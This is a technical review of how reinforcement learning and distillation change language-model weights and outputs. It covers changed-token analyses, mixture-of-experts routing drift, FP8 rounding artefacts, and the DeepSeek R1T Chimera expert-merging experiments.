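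Choosing the category at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two RLVR models tested, and random vectors made the parent worse, so the vectors carry useful information. But the reasoning model still decides when to intervene and which kind of step to take, so the experiment doesn't show that the parent could achieve the same gains without it. Part of the gap between the two models may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32B parent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7B parent's 71.5%, which suggests trouble with answer format or with stopping. Steering might fix that easily, and the 32B RLVR model's recovery was highest on GSM8K, at 94%.

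The results fit the weight comparisons, in which distillation changed models far more than RLVR did. QwQ-32B went through both kinds of training and behaves like the distilled models, just as a large SFT change dominates a weight difference that also includes a small RLVR change. However, the counts of changed weights come from other RLVR models, and the agreement could also arise because a handful of vectors can probably imitate a small change better than a large one, whether or not the large one contains new skills. The other studies also suggest that distillation reuses much of what the parent model already learned. The distilled 7B model's hesitation relies on its parent's representations, and changing one direction per matrix was enough to capture most of what could be learned from 1,000 R1 solutions.

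### Which tokens change

The effect of RLVR is also narrow in the model's output. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team gave Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR versions of it the same text, then compared each version's next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO and more than 98% for the SimpleRL version, which was trained with GRPO. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

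Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, counted only the positions where the most probable token changed. These made up 1% to 4% of positions in four pairs of models. The new top token was typically the parent's second most probable. The parent's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different tokens, was about 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as elsewhere.

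These few tokens strongly affect accuracy. The Alibaba team let the base model answer AIME 2024 problems but used the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing around 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers lowered its accuracy to 8%. Matching the much stronger DAPO model's 44% took about 280 tokens per answer.

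Akgül and colleagues report that a similar replacement reproduced the RLVR model's accuracy exactly, but their design guarantees this. They always took each model's most likely token and used the RLVR model's choice wherever the two disagreed, so the output was always the RLVR model's own answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by sampling at random from the parent wherever the two models agreed. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% and its RLVR version 19.3%. Taking about 4% of the tokens from the RLVR version raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the RLVR version's gain.

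The studies disagree about how much of the effect of fine-tuning comes from the opening words. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between the base and RLVR models peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small after that. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze every weight in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added after the last layer. The vector closed more than half the gap to full training, mostly by making the model start with "To". Supplying that word alone gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. On the harder AIME problems, however, Zhang and colleagues recovered only 35% of the gain by making the model start with "Alright".

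Most of the later tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than expressions of doubt. In a sample of successful answers, about 75% of the replacements were of this kind, and about 2% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". Forcing the parent to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%, so a simple rule for inserting the word doesn't reproduce whatever RLVR taught this model about hesitating.

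### Small weight changes and changed tokens

A small weight change usually shifts the scores of possible next tokens only slightly. Suppose a model has two candidates, and training shifts the difference between their scores by 0.2 in favour of the less likely one. If the more likely token had a probability of 99%, it drops to 98.8% and stays ahead, but if it had 52%, it drops to 47% and is no longer the more likely token. Small weight changes should therefore alter the most likely token at only a few positions, mostly where the model was already uncertain.

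This explains much of the pattern, but any small change, including random noise, would produce a similar one. It doesn't explain why the new tokens lead to better answers. When Akgül and colleagues replaced the same tokens with random alternatives from the parent's top 20, accuracy did not improve. The DAPO model also overturned some of its parent's confident predictions, so its score changes can't all have been small.

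The Qwen Pilot Team suggests a further reason in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026). In DAPO, how hard a sampled token pushes on the model's scores is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 20% therefore pushes 80 times as hard as one with 99%, if the reward and other factors are equal. When the team stopped the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, it learned much less. This helps to explain where training concentrates its effort. It can't fully explain why other positions stay the same, because every position uses the same weights.

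Every token passes through all the layers of a dense model, so each changed matrix can affect it. The small number of changed tokens is therefore not the result of a small number of changed weights. Models trained in 32-bit precision do just as well even though all their weights change, so the size and direction of the changes are more likely to matter than how many weights change. To separate the effects of size and direction, researchers could add random changes of the same size to the parent model and count how many preferred tokens switch. If about as many switched as after fine-tuning, their small number would come mostly from the size of the weight changes, and only the choice of tokens would reflect what the model learned.

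### Substitutes and missing attention changes

An adapter can match a model's performance without working the same way. Akgül and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters to imitate four RLVR models, changing only the attention matrices, and the adapters matched those models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Ward's adapter changed both the attention and feed-forward matrices, and the feed-forward parts mattered most. The two studies used different models and kinds of training, but neither shows where full training stores reasoning. Like the experiments that trained very few parameters, they show that a simple change is sufficient.

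Transcoder adapters stay closer to the real difference because they learn to reproduce a finished model's internal activations. Even so, a feature may represent a new computation or just an old one whose output has been rotated or rescaled. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for two models, on a distilled Llama model and its base to find features that affect the use of "wait". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that crosscoders and similar methods can also mistake a rotated feature for a new one, so a feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model still has to be tested.

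Transcoder adapters also don't capture changes to attention, because they keep the reasoning model's attention in place. The hybrid shows that these changes aren't enough to produce reasoning, but they may still be necessary, and they may be substantial in distilled models. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that distillation and SFT made many new attention heads important for solving maths problems, while GRPO added far fewer. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation in a distilled 7B model, so their account may be missing more than it would for an RLVR model. They suggest training a similar sparse adapter on the difference in attention outputs, which would show how attention and MLP changes work together.

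## Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small share of its feed-forward weights for each token, and often uses different ones for the next. Subtracting one MoE checkpoint from another still shows every changed weight, but not which of those weights the model uses when it answers a question.

### How an MoE layer works

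An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers. Each has 256 routed experts, of which a token uses 8, and one shared expert that every token uses. The model's 14,848 routed experts hold nearly all of its 671 billion weights.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formulas. The router has one vector eᵢ for each routed expert. For a token with vector u, it computes a score for every expert:

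sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a small correction that evens out the experts' workloads. It then divides each selected expert's score by the sum of all eight, which gives that expert's gate, gᵢ. The other 248 gates are zero. The layer's output is

output = u + E_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u)

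where Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i.

The correction bᵢ affects which experts the layer selects but not their gates. After each training step, the software lowers bᵢ by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. Two checkpoints can therefore route tokens differently because of recent workloads, and an analyst who subtracts only the matrices would miss this. DeepSeek also limits each token to experts on at most four machines. The router picks the machines by their experts' highest scores, so a change in one score can change which machine it picks and replace several experts at once.

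### Near-ties between experts

The selection is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a score can have a large effect. Suppose a layer has three experts and selects two per token, and each expert's output is a single number:

| Expert | Score before | Score after | Gate before | Gate after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
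| C | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, the experts contribute 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Fine-tuning raises C's score by 0.002, which puts it ahead of B, and the contribution falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. No expert has changed, and the router may not have changed either, because the scores also depend on u. A small change in the attention matrices or in any earlier layer can reverse the order of B and C.

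Even rounding errors can change which experts a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model selects. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B in two programs, one built for generating text and one for training. On answers to 2,048 maths problems, the programs selected different experts in about 10% of routing decisions. For 94% of tokens, the selection differed in at least one layer. When the training program reused the other program's selections, the KL divergence between their token probabilities fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075. A dense model with 8 billion weights had a divergence of 0.00064, so routing seems to explain most of the extra disagreement in the MoE model.

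An analyst comparing the routing of a parent model and its fine-tuned version should run both in the same software with the same settings. It would also help to measure how often the parent's routing differs after a harmless change, such as processing a different number of texts at once.

### Splitting a layer's change

Suppose fine-tuning also changed the experts in the example, raising A's output from 1 to 1.1 and C's from −1 to −0.5. The contribution is now 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.46, which is 0.94 lower than the original 1.4. If g′ and E′ are the new gates and experts, this change splits exactly into three parts:

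| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed experts, old routing | Σ gᵢ (E′ᵢ − Eᵢ) | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Changed routing, old experts | Σ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ) Eᵢ | −0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = −1.20 |
| Interaction | Σ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ)(E′ᵢ − Eᵢ) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

C's output changed five times as much as A's, but it adds nothing to the first part because the old router didn't select C for this token. The change in C affects this token only because the new router selects C. An expert can therefore have a large weight difference and hardly affect the model's answers if the router rarely selects it.

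The weights alone aren't enough to calculate these parts, because the gates and the experts' outputs depend on the input. An analyst has to run the parent on real text and save the vector that enters each MoE layer for each token. The analyst then applies both routers to that vector and runs the old and new versions of every expert that either router selected on it. Averaging the size of each part over many tokens shows which one dominates. The choice of text matters, because maths solutions and casual conversation may use different experts.

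This procedure gives both versions of a layer the same input, but in the fine-tuned model, changes to earlier layers have already altered that input. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with vectors from the fine-tuned model. Applying the parent's router to those vectors shows how much of the rerouting comes from the new inputs and how much from changes to the router's weights.

In *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) made a similar split for seven open MoE models. They kept the weights fixed and instead changed the input, giving each model the same questions with and without a worked example. The changed gates altered the MoE block's output by 9% to 14% of its size, which was only 2% to 6% of the size of the main data stream. The change due to content was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as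 the change due to the gates.

While running three of the models, they then added only the routing part, which changed the preferred token at 3.1% to 4.0% of positions. Random changes of the same size had 58% to 74% as much effect, so most of the effect came from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. This is good evidence that frequent rerouting doesn't have to change a model's behaviour much. It doesn't show how large the routing part is after reasoning training, because that training changes the experts and the router as well as the inputs.

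### Unequal exposure to training data

A routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes 8/256 of the tokens on average, or about 3%. In a batch of a million tokens, the attention matrices and the shared expert are trained on all million, while an average routed expert is trained on about 31,000. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an expert gets no direct gradient from a token the router does not send to it, because slightly changing the expert's weights would not affect the layer's output for that token.

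An expert may have few changed weights only because the training data rarely activated it. If a model trains on English maths problems, an expert that mainly handles French may hardly change, but this wouldn't show that the expert is unnecessary for reasoning in French. Experts' unequal exposure to the training data may also help explain why the sparsest RLVR update in Zhu and colleagues' survey was in an MoE model.

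An analyst could plot each expert's change against the number of training tokens that selected it, to check whether the experts used more often also changed more. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can estimate each expert's usage by running the parent model on similar problems.

The Adam optimiser makes the relationship between how many tokens an expert processes and how much its weights change less direct. Suppose a weight gets a gradient in only one step out of ten, always with the same value g. Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient are then about 0.1g and 0.1g². Dividing 0.1g by the square root of 0.1g² gives a magnitude of 0.32, so the weight moves at about a third of full speed despite getting only a tenth of the gradients. An expert that processes a few tokens in every batch can move at close to full speed if those tokens push its weights in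 a consistent direction. But with less data per step, its gradients are noisier and probably cancel more often.

Adam can also change the weights of an expert that no token is using, because momentum and weight decay can both change weights whose current gradient is zero (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*). At a common momentum setting, only a tenth of the movement from a single gradient comes in the first step, and the rest comes over later steps. Weight decay matters less in reinforcement learning. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay setting of 0.1, it shrinks a weight by about 0.01% in 1,000 steps, too little to show up in a bf16 file.

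Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested number formats on a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all its 32-bit weights changed in a single update, which means few of its experts can have stayed unchanged.

Many developers complicate router comparisons by adding a balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. Ahrac and colleagues show that this loss gives every expert's router vector a gradient from every token, including tokens that went to other experts. They trained two models of about a billion weights, one with this loss and one with bias corrections like DeepSeek's. The average cosine between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias corrections.

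In a router that uses softmax, adding the same vector to every router vector eᵢ shifts all the scores for a token by the same amount, so the selection and the gates stay the same even if the added vector is large. Subtracting the average change from each vector's change before measuring its size would exclude this shared part.

Exposure also makes it harder to interpret the results of *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train an MoE model from the Qwen3 family to reason about sound. Near the last layer, the router changed by about 0.18% of its size and the experts by about 0.06%, and many experts hardly changed. *Audio-DeepThinker* concludes that the model learned to reason by reorganising its routing rather than by rewriting its experts' knowledge. But every token trains the router, while each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens, and the paper doesn't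 compare each expert's change with how often the router selected it. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, since the experts changed more than the router in the first layer (0.11% against 0.03%). Testing the paper's conclusion would require splitting the layers' outputs.

### 8-bit files

DeepSeek publishes V3 and R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format. The version it uses has three fraction bits, which give 8 values between neighbouring powers of two, compared with 128 in bf16. Its largest value is 448. To make good use of this small range, the software divides each matrix into blocks of 128 × 128 weights and gives each block its own scale, equal to the block's largest absolute weight divided by 448. The file contains each block's scale and an 8-bit number for each weight, and multiplying the two gives the weight's approximate value.

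When a block's largest weight changes, so does the scale for the other 16,383. Suppose the largest weight grows from 0.448 to 0.4928, which raises the scale from 0.001 to 0.0011. Near 20, the 8-bit format can store only even numbers, so three other weights in the block might change like this:

| Weight before | Weight after | 8-bit number before | 8-bit number after | Value read before | Value read after |
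|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 20 | 18 | 0.0200 | 0.0198 |
| 0.0200 | 0.0220 | 20 | 20 | 0.0200 | 0.0220 |
| 0.0213 | 0.0228 | 22 | 20 | 0.0220 | 0.0220 |

The weight in the top row did not change, but both its 8-bit number and its value appear to have changed. Comparing the 8-bit numbers alone would miss the middle weight's 10% increase, and comparing the values would miss the bottom weight's 7% increase. A change in one weight can therefore make almost a whole block look changed while hiding real changes elsewhere in the block.

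Coarse rounding hides changes even when the scale stays the same. At a scale of 0.001, a weight of 0.02 has to move by 0.001 before its 8-bit number changes. At the learning rate that DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, that would take over 300 steps in the same direction, compared with 21 in bf16.

Different parts of the model also use different number formats. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the router, embeddings, output head and normalisation layers stay in bf16 or 32-bit during training, a higher precision than the experts use. If the released files follow the same division, small changes are much easier to see in the router than in the experts, so a higher share of changed weights in the router would be weak evidence that training affected it more.

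Converting both files to bf16 makes them easier to subtract, but it can't restore the lost precision. A useful control would be to round the parent's weights again using the fine-tuned model's scales and count how many values change. This roughly estimates how many differences rescaling alone would create. The 8-bit format is also a problem for the three-part split. Caruzzo and colleagues excluded models whose experts ran in a compressed format because the parts no longer added up to the total.

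### Handling 671 billion weights

One copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form and twice that in bf16. An analyst can subtract two copies one matrix at a time, so an ordinary computer with a large disk is enough. Decomposing the differences takes longer. The routed experts have three matrices each, 44,544 in total, and at one second per matrix the work would take more than 12 hours.

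Running the model is much harder. Eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can't hold one copy of the weights, and the smallest unit DeepSeek used to process prompts had 32 processors. The three-part split can be done with less hardware. Because the text is fixed, the analyst can process all the tokens through one layer, save the results, and then load the next layer. Each layer has about 12 billion weights, so both versions of a layer fit on a single large processor in 8-bit form. But this method doesn't work well for generating new answers, because each token has to pass through all the layers before the next one can start. Swapping modules and testing the result on AIME would therefore require a large cluster.

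### Routing drift and frozen routers

Developers study routing changes mainly because such changes can make reinforcement learning fail. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If an update sends the token to different experts, this ratio can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer was good.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that after each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer were different. Ma and colleagues also found 10% without any update, but they counted routing decisions in which at least one of the eight experts differed. If usually only one differed, then just over 1% of the selected experts were different. An update therefore seems to cause far more rerouting than rounding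 does, although Zheng and colleagues don't give a baseline for the same weights run twice.

The 10% figure doesn't show how far routing moves over a whole run. If the same near-tied experts keep swapping places, the final model's routing could still be close to the parent's. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that routing became steadily more consistent from one version of the model to the next as training continued. Measuring the total drift would require comparing the parent and the final model directly.

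Zheng and colleagues first handled the problem with routing replay, which records the experts selected before an update and reuses them when calculating the new probabilities. Without it, their GRPO training didn't converge properly. They then developed GSPO, which compares the probability of the whole answer rather than of each token and doesn't need replay. The problem doesn't always arise, though. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a GRPO run on an MoE model collapsed at step 10, but a later run on the same model stayed healthy for all 50 steps.

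Another option is to freeze the router. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi compared two runs of a large MoE model that differed only in whether the router could change. These are the figures for one layer with 384 experts:

| | Start | Trainable router, after 20 steps | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load of the busiest expert, relative to the average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
| Experts with less than a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

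Xiaomi then put the original router back into the step-20 model and changed nothing else. The loads returned almost to their starting levels, and benchmark scores didn't change. The router's changes had therefore caused the imbalance without measurably improving the model's ability. An analyst who subtracted the two checkpoints could easily have mistaken those changes for part of what the model had learned. A router might still learn something useful in a run longer than twenty steps. However, the model with the frozen router kept improving normally, so at least some of the gains don't require changes to the router.

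Zhang and colleagues had less success with freezing the router, which didn't make training satisfactorily stable in a model with 385 million weights trained on number puzzles. Their model had eight experts per layer and used only one per token, so switching a token to another expert replaced the layer's entire expert output for that token. Changes in attention could still cause such switches with the router frozen, so a weight difference of zero in the router doesn't mean that tokens still go to the same experts.

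Replay can also affect which experts change. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes two forms, which reuse the expert selections made either by the training software or by the software that generated the answers. *PR2* (2026) warns that fixing the selection can keep gradients from experts that the router would soon have used. Jin and colleagues add that token probabilities don't reveal the difference. If two experts give the same output for a token, the model makes the same prediction with either one, but only the selected expert gets a direct gradient. Two training runs could therefore produce models that behave alike but have their largest changes in different experts.

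## Weight comparisons of DeepSeek and Qwen mixture-of-experts models

Two published counts compare a mixture-of-experts model before and after a whole run of reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with UloRL-A3B, a version trained with GRPO on maths problems:

| Parent | Fine-tuned model | Counting rule | Number format | Unchanged |
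|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | bf16, probably converted from 8-bit files | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | Relative test | bf16 | 91.7% |

The difference between the two figures means little because the counting rules and the starting models both differ. V3-Base had only been pretrained, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B was a hybrid model that could already reason at length.

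The R1-Zero figure is harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues say all their models are in bf16, so they presumably converted DeepSeek's 8-bit files first, but conversion can't restore changes hidden by the coarser 8-bit rounding. Suppose a weight of 0.02 moved up or down at random on each of 8,000 steps, at the learning rate DeepSeek used. It would typically finish about 0.00027 from where it started. Neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart at that size, so most such weights would show a change. With an 8-bit scale of 0.001, neighbouring values are 0.002 apart, and only about one weight in ten would show a change. This is a rough calculation for one weight size, but it shows that 86% unchanged is compatible with training that updated every weight.

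Mukherjee and colleagues instead suggest that long training adds few new changes after a while. They base this on R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many as their PRIME model, and still had a similar share of unchanged weights. The 8-bit format could explain the similarity equally well. R1-Zero is also missing from their appendix on stricter tolerances.

Neither team breaks its count down by expert. Each reports it as one row in a table and maps in detail where the changes fall only for dense models. For R1-Zero, the total is nearly a count for the routed experts alone, since they hold about 654 billion of the 671 billion weights. Whether all or none of the other 17 billion changed would shift the total by only 2.5 percentage points. The total is consistent with changes spread evenly over all 14,848 routed experts, or with changes to every weight in about one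 expert in seven and none in the rest.

### Newer models, one update at a time

The second possibility looks unlikely. Hu and colleagues tracked the expert matrices of a Qwen3-30B-A3B model through ten consecutive updates. In bf16, 98% of the matrices changed in every update, and only 14 never changed. But each matrix has about 1.6 million weights and counts as changed if even one of them changes. The result rules out large groups of experts that training left unchanged, but the others may still have changed by very different amounts.

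For newer and larger models, the published figures come mostly from engineers who want to send fewer weights between machines during training. Hu and colleagues found that, after the first few updates, more than 99.5% of the weights in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed the same in each update. In GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the share was between 98% and 99%. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites the hosting company Fireworks, which found that more than 98% of bf16 weights were identical between consecutive checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor sent only the differences in the weights at each step when it trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write code.

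All of these figures describe neighbouring checkpoints, not a finished model and its parent.

### The distance between R1 and V3-0324

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) breaks a weight comparison down by type of matrix. The team, from the German firm TNG Technology Consulting, wanted a model that reasons as well as R1 but writes less, so they combined R1 with V3-0324, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's chat model V3.

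They first measured how much each matrix differs between the two models:

distance = ‖W_R1 − W_V3-0324‖ / √n

The numerator is the size of the weight difference ΔW, measured in the usual way, and n is the number of weights in the matrix. Dividing by √n gives the typical difference per weight. For example, if ΔW has four entries and a size of 0.05, the distance is 0.05 / √4 = 0.025. This avoids the problem with matrix size that affected Shao and Wu's raw distances.

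The routed experts differed by a fairly even amount throughout the model, apart from distinct patterns in the first and last layers. Differences in the shared experts varied much more with depth. Their gate matrices were almost identical in the early layers and very different in the final ones, and the attention matrices followed a similar pattern. Klagges and colleagues show these differences in a colour map but do not give figures for each layer.

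They then combined the models with this rule:

W_merged = (1 − λ) W_V3-0324 + λ W_R1, if the distance is greater than δ

W_merged = W_V3-0324, otherwise

Here λ is R1's share of the mixture, and δ is a threshold that excludes nearly identical matrices from it. With δ at about 1.5, the mixture still included most of the attention and routed-expert matrices. At 2.5 it excluded most of the shared experts, and at higher thresholds it also excluded the attention matrices, leaving only the routed experts that differed most.

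These thresholds can't be in the units of the formula. A distance of 1.5 would mean that a typical weight differs by 1.5, but most weights in models like these are a few hundredths or smaller. Klagges and colleagues never name the unit, but their histogram of distances starts at 10⁻³, so they probably mean thousandths. They may instead have subtracted the stored 8-bit numbers without multiplying by the scales. The distances would then depend partly on each block's largest weight, and the ranking of the three groups would be less reliable.

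If the unit is thousandths, the lowest threshold is a typical difference of 0.0015 per weight. A weight would need about 500 steps in one direction to move that far at DeepSeek's learning rate for reinforcement learning, but only 30 at the starting rate for supervised fine-tuning. R1 went through both kinds of training, so most of the difference probably comes from supervised fine-tuning.

It is also unclear which model's weights changed. R1 and V3-0324 were both trained from V3-Base, so subtracting one from the other also picks up V3-0324's own post-training. The distance is the same whether a weight changed by 0.002 only in R1 or only in V3-0324. The large distances for routed experts may therefore reflect V3-0324's training in coding and tool use as much as R1's training in reasoning. Subtracting V3-Base from each model separately would show how much each one changed, and all three sets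 of weights are public.

### R1's experts inside V3-0324

The project's best-known result is an extreme case of the mixture. Klagges and colleagues combined all of R1's routed experts, at full strength, with the rest of V3-0324, including its router, attention matrices and shared experts. They did no further training. TNG Technology Consulting's model card, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, gives the release date as 27 April 2025.

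The combined model performed at about R1's level on AIME 2024, the programming test BigCodeBench and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation, and it wrote about 40% fewer tokens. It is surprising that the model worked at all, because V3-0324's router had never sent a token to R1's experts. The comparison with R1 is loose, though, because a gap of two or three AIME problems could easily be chance. For most of their mixtures, Klagges and colleagues also report an "intelligence score" that averages AIME with MT-Bench. V3-0324 is a chat model, so the MT-Bench half of that score is a poor measure of long reasoning.

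TNG's later comments suggest that the first Chimera had weaknesses. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) introduces a successor that adds a third source of weights, DeepSeek's R1-0528 update of R1. TNG calls the successor "much more intelligent" than the first Chimera and describes its consistent use of the reasoning tags as a major improvement. Because the successor also contains weights from a stronger reasoning model, its better scores don't show which parts of the first Chimera were at fault.

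The reduction in tokens may be the most informative result. R1 and the Chimera have the same routed experts, so they differ only in the other 17 billion weights, about 2.5% of the total. Replacing those weights shortened the answers by 40%. The length of R1's answers must therefore depend heavily on its attention matrices, shared experts, router or other small components, even if its accuracy doesn't.

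### A sharp switch near an even mixture

Klagges and colleagues also varied R1's share of the mixture between zero and one. General performance improved fairly smoothly as the share rose, but R1's reasoning format appeared suddenly. R1 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, which V3-0324 doesn't do. The researchers started every answer with the opening tag and counted how often the model later wrote the closing one. Mixtures with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually did, and those with a smaller share generally didn't. The threshold was the same whether the researchers mixed all the weights or only the routed experts. The number of output tokens also rose steeply near an even mixture, though less so when they mixed only the experts.

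A sudden switch isn't surprising in itself, since even a small change in the weights can alter which token is most likely. That doesn't explain why the switch should come so close to one half. Rounding might. Klagges and colleagues saved the mixtures in the same format as the original models, which for DeepSeek means 8 bits. Suppose a weight has the 8-bit number 20 in V3-0324 and 22 in R1, with the same scale in both, and the format has no number in between:

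| R1 share | Exact mixture | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 20.600 | 20 |
| 0.490 | 20.980 | 20 |
| 0.504 | 21.008 | 22 |
| 0.800 | 21.600 | 22 |

If a weight is one step apart in the two models, the mixture stores V3-0324's value when R1's share is below one half and R1's value when it is above. All such weights would flip together, so the mixture would change abruptly at one half and hardly at all on either side. Weights several steps apart, and many of those in blocks with different scales, would change more gradually, which may be why general performance rose smoothly. Repeating the mixtures in bf16 would test this explanation. If the switch became gradual or moved away from one half, the original switch would be largely due to the file format.

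This also affects the threshold experiments, because Klagges and colleagues ran them with equal shares of both models, just below the switch. As they raised the threshold, answers became steadily shorter, while the intelligence score stayed level up to a threshold of about 3 and then fell. Small changes to the mixture may therefore alter the length of answers far more here than they would further from the switch.

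### Does R1's reasoning sit in its routed experts?

Klagges and colleagues hypothesize that R1's routed experts play a central role in its better reasoning, and that V3-0324's other parts are good enough to work with those experts. The Chimera supports the second hypothesis fairly well but is much weaker evidence for the first.

The main problem is that the routed experts, which come from R1, hold 97.5% of the Chimera's weights, so the model would be expected to resemble R1. The other 2.5% come from V3-0324, a close relative of R1. That percentage understates the size of the replacement, because only about 37 billion weights process any given token, and about 17 billion of those, nearly half, come from V3-0324. The other 20 billion belong to routed experts.

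R1 and V3-0324 also mix unusually well. Klagges and colleagues report that none of their mixtures was broken or even performed poorly. If almost every mixture works, the success of one is little reason to single out the parts it took from R1.

The decline at high thresholds doesn't clearly support the first hypothesis, even though performance fell only when routed experts started to drop out. The routed experts include the matrices that differ most, so they would drop out last in any case. By then, nearly all the other weights already came from V3-0324, and any further step had to bring the mixture as a whole closer to V3-0324.

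The obvious control is the reverse transplant, putting V3-0324's routed experts into R1. Klagges and colleagues report only mixtures of all the weights and mixtures of the routed experts, so they don't show what R1's attention, router and shared experts can do without its routed experts. If the reverse model reasoned nearly as well as R1, the routed experts would not be special. A drop to V3-0324's level would greatly strengthen the first hypothesis.

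Even then, V3-0324 would complicate the comparison because it already has some reasoning ability. The original V3 had probably learned some mathematics in post-training, and V3-0324 is an improved version of it. V3-0324's attention matrices may therefore have learned some of the same things as R1's. The Chimera shows that R1's experts can work without R1's own attention matrices, but not that they can work without attention matrices trained for reasoning. Putting R1-Zero's experts into V3-Base would be a cleaner test because R1-Zero was trained directly from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning.

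### Other pairs and the role of the router

A pair of dense Qwen models gives the first hypothesis some indirect support. In *GRIP*, Wu and Lin (2026) mixed the weights of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They varied the Thinking model's share from zero to one in either the attention or the feed-forward matrices and kept all other weights at an even mixture. Varying the attention share barely affected accuracy, while varying the feed-forward share strongly affected accuracy and the length of answers. The difference in size between components is a smaller problem here than with R1, since the feed-forward matrices hold about three times as many weights as the attention matrices, whereas in R1 they hold nearly forty times as many as everything else.

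The two studies' results are less consistent on output length. Attention hardly affected length in the Qwen pair, but replacing the parts outside the routed experts shortened the Chimera's output by 40%. Those parts include the shared experts and three ordinary feed-forward layers, so their feed-forward weights could be responsible for the reduction. Mixing only R1's attention matrices into the Chimera would show whether they are.

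So and colleagues also show that answers can be shortened without treating parts of the model separately. A plain average of all the weights, with 80% from the Thinking model, used 15% fewer tokens than the Thinking model and scored 75.7% across five tests, compared with the Thinking model's 76.0%. When they used reinforcement learning to choose a separate share for each of 74 parts, the reduction in tokens rose to 27% and the score was 76.5%. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) applied plain averaging to the MoE versions of the same pair, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Plain averaging gives every matrix the same share, so it can't separate the experts from the rest of the model.

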